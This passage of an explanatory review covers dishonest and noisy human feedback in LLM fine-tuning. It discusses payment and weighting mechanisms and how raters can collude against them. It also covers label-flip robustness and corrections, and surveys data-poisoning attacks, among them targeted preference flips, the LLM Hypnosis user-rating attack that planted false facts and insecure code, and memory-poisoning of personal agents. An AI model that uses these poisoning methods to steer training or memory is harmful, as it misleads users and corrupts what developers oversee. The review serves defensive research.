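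They tested the payments with Llama-2 7B, an older open model, on two tasks with simulated groups. In the first, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other wanted a funny one. In the second, the groups disagreed about whether to favor quality or faithfulness in summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers had groups overstate their size or exaggerate how far their tastes differed from the other group's. Both lies gave the lying group a model it liked better, but once the researchers subtracted the payments, honesty was best in every case. The payment formula already guarantees that honesty is best, so the more informative result is that such simple lies work without payments.

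### Giving more weight to accurate people

Some questions have a correct answer that becomes known later, and a system can then reward accuracy without using money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, describe a navigation service that asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested. It averages their answers, giving some drivers more weight than others, and uses the result to train a language model. When data from road sensors arrives, the service multiplies each driver's weight by

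1 − α × (average squared error of the driver's answers)

where α is a small positive number and the error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, 1 for congestion and 0 for none.

Because the error is squared, a driver who wants as much weight as possible does best by answering honestly. If she thinks the chance of congestion is 60%, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 when she says 60% and 0.28 when she says 80%. A cruder rule can reward exaggeration. If the service gives a weight of 1 to answers within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5 and 0 to the rest, the same driver can expect a weight of 0.3 when she says 60% and 0.6 when she says 80%.

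Hao and Duan prove that after *T* rounds, the service's total error exceeds that of the best single driver by at most an amount proportional to √*T*, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. A median would not achieve this, because it does not shift weight over time to the best-informed person. Ignoring extreme answers makes sense when people have different tastes, but on a question of fact, an extreme answer may come from the only person who can see the road.

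In a simulation with five people, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were in use. Their method corrected more of the original model's mistakes than the alternatives they tried, including the median.

Hao and Duan's proof assumes that people want influence for its own sake. A driver who wants less traffic on her street might accept a lower weight in exchange for sending other drivers elsewhere. The labellers in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model similarly care about the final policy rather than their influence, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

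### Paying for answers that nobody can check

If no correct answer ever becomes known, a system can still compare people's answers with one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests that payments based on such comparisons could help collect honest feedback for RLHF. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described one such payment method, peer prediction, in 2005.

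Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are faulty. A rater notices a fault in 60% of the faulty replies and thinks she sees one in 10% of the sound ones. If she sees a fault, there is a 40% chance that a second rater also sees one. If she doesn't, the chance is 15%. Paying raters only for agreeing would encourage them to hide faults, because even a rater who sees one expects the other to say "no fault" 60% of the time.

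Peer prediction instead treats her report as a forecast of what the other rater will say. "Fault" counts as forecasting a 40% chance that the other rater reports a fault, and "no fault" as forecasting a 15% chance. She receives $1 minus the squared error of that forecast. If the other rater is honest and she sees a fault, she can expect $0.76 for reporting it and $0.70 for hiding it. If she sees none, she can expect $0.87 for saying so and $0.81 for inventing one.

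Honest rating is an equilibrium, but so is always saying "no fault" without reading the replies. If both raters do this, each earns about $0.98, compared with an average of $0.85 when both are honest. A designer can discourage this by paying for agreement on the same reply and subtracting the agreement between reports on different replies, so that raters who always say "no fault" earn nothing. But raters could still agree to say "fault" whenever a reply is longer than 100 words. If half of the replies are that long, this earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 for honest raters.

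Peer prediction also requires the designer to know the 40% and 15% figures. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Accurate predictions earn a separate reward.

Suppose many of the same raters judge one faulty reply, and 60% of them report the fault. Those who saw it predict that 40% will report it, and the others predict 15%. The geometric average of these predictions is about 27%, so reporting a fault scores ln(0.60/0.27) = 0.80, while reporting no fault scores −0.54. For a sound reply, the scores are −0.50 and 0.09. A rater who sees a fault doesn't know whether the reply is really faulty, but her expected score is 0.28 if she reports the fault and −0.29 if she hides it.

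This reasoning holds only if many raters start from the same beliefs about how common faults are, and a group can exploit it by acting together. If 20% of the raters agree to report a fault in a sound reply while predicting that only 15% will do so, the share of "fault" reports rises to 28%, above the average prediction of 16%. The false "fault" report then scores 0.55, and an honest "no fault" report scores −0.14.

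Both methods also assume that raters care only about the payment. A seller who stands to make $10,000 if a chatbot recommends her product won't rate it honestly to earn an extra six cents.

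## How much false feedback can a trained model absorb?

Some false feedback will reach the training data whatever voting rules or payments a developer uses. The harm depends on how many labels are false and, even more, on which comparisons they affect.

In RLHF, the reward model learns from each pair of compared responses by reducing the loss

−ln σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

where *r* is a response's score and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. A response's score then reflects how much likelier the language model has become to produce it since this training began.

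*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) describes the simplest model of error, in which each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half. If 80% of raters prefer A and the flip probability is 20%, correct labels for A make up 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the total, and flipped labels from raters who chose B add 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 68% of the labels still favour A. The score gap between A and B shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. However, the developer needs nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure which response raters prefer.

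### What random flips do

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 human comparisons, after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered a small model's accuracy on the test labels by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the two responses in a comparison shrank faster, halving at 16% swapped labels for the small model and at 33% for a two-billion-parameter model. Accuracy doesn't measure this gap because it depends only on which response scores higher.

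Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. At 10% false labels, the small model reversed 11% of its preferences, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of all its preferences must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. With half the labels swapped, the reward model's picks scored no higher than random ones when rated by the model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching them would have seen steady improvement.

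Other experiments also found small losses at moderate rates of false feedback. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained with DPO on a planning task beat a comparison model 83% of the time with 10% of labels flipped and 80% with 30% flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that 25% random noise lowered a reward model's average benchmark score from 0.843 to 0.804. Its reasoning score fell from 0.804 to 0.722, but its safety score hardly changed.

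Automatic checkers can also give false rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of rewards corrupted. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. In a choice between two options, a 70% error rate would favour the wrong one. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, and false rewards may not favour any one of them, which might explain the higher tolerance.

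Estimates of how many labels are already wrong vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5–20%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF. Wu's 50 human participants agreed with HH-RLHF's labels only 56% of the time. If they and the original raters made independent errors at the same rate, each group was wrong about a third of the time. Some of this disagreement may reflect different tastes, but Wu's "0%" condition probably already contained many false labels.

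### Errors that lean one way

Random errors partly cancel out, but biases that raters share do not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions and what they have recently seen can push their judgements in one direction on certain kinds of prompt. A reward model would then learn this bias as if it were a preference.

Suppose 60% of raters would honestly prefer the shorter of two replies, but a fifth of all raters are tired and always pick the longer one. The shorter reply's share falls to 48%, so the preference reverses even though only 12% of the labels are false. If the same number of flips were random, its share would be 57.6%. As with the hidden booking failure, collecting more ratings wouldn't correct the reversal.

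Some biases in feedback do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, raters label which response they prefer and how strongly. When these labels were systematically shifted, the average benchmark score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 without noise. This may be because the shift changed the strength of the preferences but not their direction.

Like the noisily rational human, honest raters probably err most when two responses are close in quality. To test where false labels do the most damage, Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps in one run and the 30% with the largest in another. The table shows how many test preferences the small model reversed.

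| False labels | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

For the same number of false labels, swapping the labels on the closest pairs did twice as much damage as swapping them on random pairs. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. Even so, the small effect of reversing the clearest pairs is surprising, because this should teach the model to prefer obviously worse responses. The experiment also exaggerates honest error, because Wu swapped the labels on every close pair, while a rater who can't tell two responses apart picks the wrong one only half the time.

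### Flips aimed at one subject

Changing what a model says about one subject takes far fewer false labels than changing its behaviour overall. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 concern a particular supplier, and 800 of those favour a balanced description over an advertisement. Flipping 300 of the 800 labels produces a tie, and flipping more gives the advertisement a majority. Even if the model gets every comparison about this supplier wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

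Random flipping would have to change 50,000 labels to produce the same tie, about 167 times as many. Targeted flipping needs fewer mainly because it leaves other subjects alone, which accounts for a factor of 100. The remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from flipping only labels that favour the balanced description, whereas random flipping also turns some labels for the advertisement into labels against it.

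Earlier work on a different kind of training, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), showed that false examples could make a model treat any text containing "James Bond" as positive. The effect carried over to other tasks, such as detecting insults. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses mathematically how few preference labels an attacker must flip to steer a reward model towards a chosen target.

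A developer may train a model on ratings from ordinary users, who can't edit the dataset but can submit false ratings. *FDI* (2024) raised this risk for programming assistants. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested it with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Simulated attackers could write prompts and rate the model's replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but couldn't write the replies. The researchers then trained the model on a mix of the attackers' ratings and ordinary feedback.

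With 200 false ratings out of 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the rate was still 73%. The number of false ratings mattered more than their share, probably because honest ratings on other subjects don't contradict them. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

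The attack needed far more false feedback to make the model repeat false claims when it had to answer in its own words. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 ratings were false, 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming habits were easier to instil and appeared in 60% of its solutions after 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. They describe the results with DPO as comparable, but report far lower rates of 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones.

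Hillel and colleagues used simulated logs instead of a live product, and they did not test any defences. A developer could limit how much one account's ratings count, but an attacker could get around that limit by opening more accounts.

These studies give only a rough idea of the damage per false label, because they measure different things. In Wu's experiment, about 16,000 random false labels lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, 100 targeted ratings moved the model's choices on one subject by about 39 points. Biased errors probably do more damage per label than random ones and less than targeted ones, because they all push in the same direction but are spread over more subjects than targeted labels are.

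### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows the flip rate ε can remove its average effect. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the loss for each label with

[(1 − ε) × (loss for the label as given) − ε × (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 20%, the correction multiplies the loss for the given label by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. In the first example, where 68% of the noisy labels favour A, the corrected loss gives A a weight of (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8, which is A's share before any labels were flipped. At a flip rate of 40%, the two multipliers grow to 3 and 2, so chance variation in the labels has a much larger effect. At 50%, the formula divides by zero, because the labels contain no information.

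Overestimating the rate is risky. A developer who assumes 30% in this example would conclude that 95% of raters prefer A. One who assumes 10% would get 72.5%, which is closer to the truth.

*Provably Robust DPO* reports that the corrected loss beat both ordinary DPO and a simpler adjustment. *CompassDPO* (2026) later tested both corrections with up to 30% of safety labels flipped. Both slowed the decline in performance, but the decline was still considerable at higher flip rates. The paper's own method, which weakens training updates that conflict with the model's current preferences, performed best at every rate.

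A single correction for the whole dataset does almost nothing against targeted flips. If an attacker flips 400 of the labels about the supplier, the balanced description's share falls to 40%. The overall flip rate is only 0.4%, so the correction formula only changes that share to 39.9%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the same idea to automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong. A checker may accept wrong answers at one rate, ρ₀, and reject right ones at another, ρ₁. The corrected reward is

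(observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, training can use a reward of 1.29 for each accepted answer and −0.14 for each rejected one. The average reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect checker.

A second version needs only ρ₁, the rate at which the checker rejects right answers. In this example, it gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.7, so training works by making wrong answers less likely. This version was less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated rate than the first, which got worse when the researchers overestimated the checker's errors.

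Cai and colleagues also made the checker's mistakes depend on how an answer was formatted, which breaks the assumption of fixed error rates. Uncorrected training lowered a small model's average score on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. To estimate ρ₁ with a real checker, they had a second model review a sample of the rejected answers. A developer could similarly have careful raters review a sample of human labels, but where people's tastes differ, a rater's disagreement with a label doesn't show that the label was false.

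### When the error rate is unknown

Some newer methods estimate errors pair by pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary between pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the preferences of the model being trained to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or a near tie, and accordingly reinforces, reverses or largely ignores it.

This can correct isolated mistakes, but it relies on the model to assess its own feedback. If the model already favours the advertisement, honest labels against the advertisement will look flipped. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent had a similar weakness, because it trusted advisers more when they agreed with it.

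Other methods assume an attacker and limit only how many labels the attacker can change. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the attacker sees each true label before deciding whether to flip it, but has a fixed number of flips, like the player who may tell a few lies in the Rényi–Ulam game. The learner can't query the same label twice. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training robots, needs only an upper limit on the share of false labels, and lets the robot's policy disagree with up to that share of the labels.

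*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) proves upper bounds on the damage an attacker can do by arbitrarily changing a share ε of the data. When the data covers fewer of the possible strategies, the bound grows with √ε. Cutting the share of false labels from 4% to 1% then only halves the bound on worst-case damage, so the first few false labels may do the most harm.

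Guarantees of this kind offer little protection for rare subjects. If the guarantee allows any 1% of 100,000 labels to be false, an attacker could have changed all 1,000 labels about the supplier. A developer who needs a guarantee for the supplier must limit the false labels on that subject or find evidence that doesn't come from the ratings.

### Telling a change of mind from a planted memory

A personalised agent can go wrong without retraining, because it keeps notes about its user and acts on them later. Suppose it has noted that an engineer likes detailed explanations, and it then reads that she wants short summaries without code. She may have changed her mind, or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document the agent opened.

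*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) trains a system to decide what to do with such a claim. The system can keep the old note, add a new one, limit a note to one setting, replace it, or hold the claim back until other evidence supports it. If it is too uncertain to choose, it asks the user, at most about once every 12 interactions.

The researchers tested CAPTURE with 96 simulated users. The table compares it with a filter that accepts changes only from the user's own messages and with a memory that favours recent statements.

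| System | Planted claims that changed a response | Genuine changes it followed |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% |
| Accepts only the user's messages | 20.0% | 74.1% |
| Favours recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% |

When attackers adapted their wording to CAPTURE, they succeeded 24.7% of the time, while the message filter let through 22.1% of attacks. The difference is not statistically significant, but the filter still followed fewer genuine changes than CAPTURE did.

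Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker can't corrupt the answer to a clarifying question. In their theory, asking carries a penalty κ and the answer is wrong with probability ε, so asking helps when κ + ε is below the error rate of deciding without asking. They measured κ at 0.094 and ε at 0.08, a total of 0.174. On matched test cases, they estimated an error rate of about 0.33 for the best rule that considers only a claim's source and how recently evidence supported the old note. On these figures, asking helps until about 24% of answers are wrong. They caution that κ and the error rates may not be on the same scale, so this threshold is only illustrative.

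The theory also assumes that answers about genuine and planted claims are equally reliable. If half the claims are planted and the attacker controls only the answers about those, the system gets every planted claim wrong and 8% of genuine ones, an overall error rate of 54%. Adding the penalty for asking gives a loss of about 0.63, nearly twice what it would lose by not asking.

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE without its questions, but never with corrupted answers. Without questions, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time instead of 11.5%, and the system followed 79.9% of genuine changes instead of 83.5%. The losses would be roughly the same if the system stopped asking because the answers were known to be worthless. If it kept relying on them, attackers would probably succeed more than 16.5% of the time, because every planted claim it asked about would get through. Attackers who controlled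 the answers would also want the system to ask, whereas the adaptive attackers in the paper chose wording that made a question less likely.

A separate test replayed the histories of 40 real people with planted claims added. When CAPTURE asked a question, it received a label the participant had given earlier, which the researchers treated as always correct. The test therefore can't show how often people would confirm a planted claim.

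An attacker may not need to control the user's answer if the user confirms the claim by mistake. About half of the successful attacks on CAPTURE came from text the user had pasted into the conversation. In another part of Wu's study, 50 people chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed only 9% of these swaps. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people noticed 33–50% of swaps involving their own moral views.

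People probably know their own working habits better than their opinion of an unfamiliar text, but a question like "You now prefer short summaries, is that right?" still invites them to agree. Asking "How long should summaries be?" doesn't reveal the planted claim, so they have to answer from their own preferences.
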